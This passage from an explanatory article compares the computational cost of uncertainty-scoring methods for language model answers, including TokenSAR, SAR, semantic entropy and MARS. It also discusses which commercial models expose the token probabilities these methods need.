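Cao and colleagues also timed the methods on A100 graphics processors, running those that didn't need one on ordinary processors. The table shows the extra time for 3,610 Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, which took about 330 seconds to generate the original answers:

| Score | Extra time | Increase over generation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised | 0.06 seconds | 0.02% |
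| STC | 6 seconds | 2% |
| TokenSAR | 49 seconds | 15% |
| CCP | 375 seconds | 113% |
| Semantic entropy | 1,071 seconds | 322% |
| SAR | 1,262 seconds | 380% |

TokenSAR added between 9% and 19% to generation time for the six models on these questions. That is only about one or two hundredths of a second per question, but TokenSAR had a lower AUROC here than the baseline that adds no time. The percentage for CCP is far above the 8% and 46% that other teams measured, because the answers were very short and took little time to generate.

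Sampling accounts for most of SAR's running time. SAR took 1,262 seconds, while SentSAR, which samples the same answers but deletes no tokens, took 1,074. The deletions therefore added about 190 seconds.

STC needs some preparation, but only once per model. Sorting the vocabulary took between 48 seconds and 34 minutes.

TokenSAR's computation grows roughly with the square of an answer's length, because it makes one comparison per token and each comparison covers the whole text. Li and colleagues write that SAR's computation grows factorially, which would be far worse, but the formula doesn't imply that. Scoring long texts is still feasible. None of the five methods took Yeh and colleagues more than five minutes for all 157 biographies with any one model, or about two seconds per biography.

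MARS needs only one pass through its small importance model. That model is about 1.6% the size of a 7-billion-parameter language model, so it should add roughly 1.5% to the computation. Even a small gain could justify so little extra computation, but it is harder to establish whether the gain appears outside its developers' own tests.

### Which models allow it

Every importance-weighting method needs the probability of each generated token, which the newest Gemini models and OpenAI's reasoning models reportedly do not return. Access can vary even among one company's models, since GPT-5.4 did return these probabilities to Pawar and colleagues, though not those of alternative tokens.

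TokenSAR and MARS need only the probability of each generated token from the language model. RAUQ and UQAC need its attention weights, and STC needs its token vectors and the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. A developer using an open model can choose any of these methods and has little reason to choose TokenSAR. But if a commercial model returns only one probability per token, deleting tokens to see how the meaning changes is one of the few ways to take meaning into account without sampling more answers.

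If a model returns no probabilities, an open model can compute them for the finished answer, as the 17 models did for ChatGPT's biographies. The score then measures how surprising the text is to the open model, which may be confident where the original model was unsure. The alternatives are to ask the original model how confident it is or to sample several answers from it and compare them.
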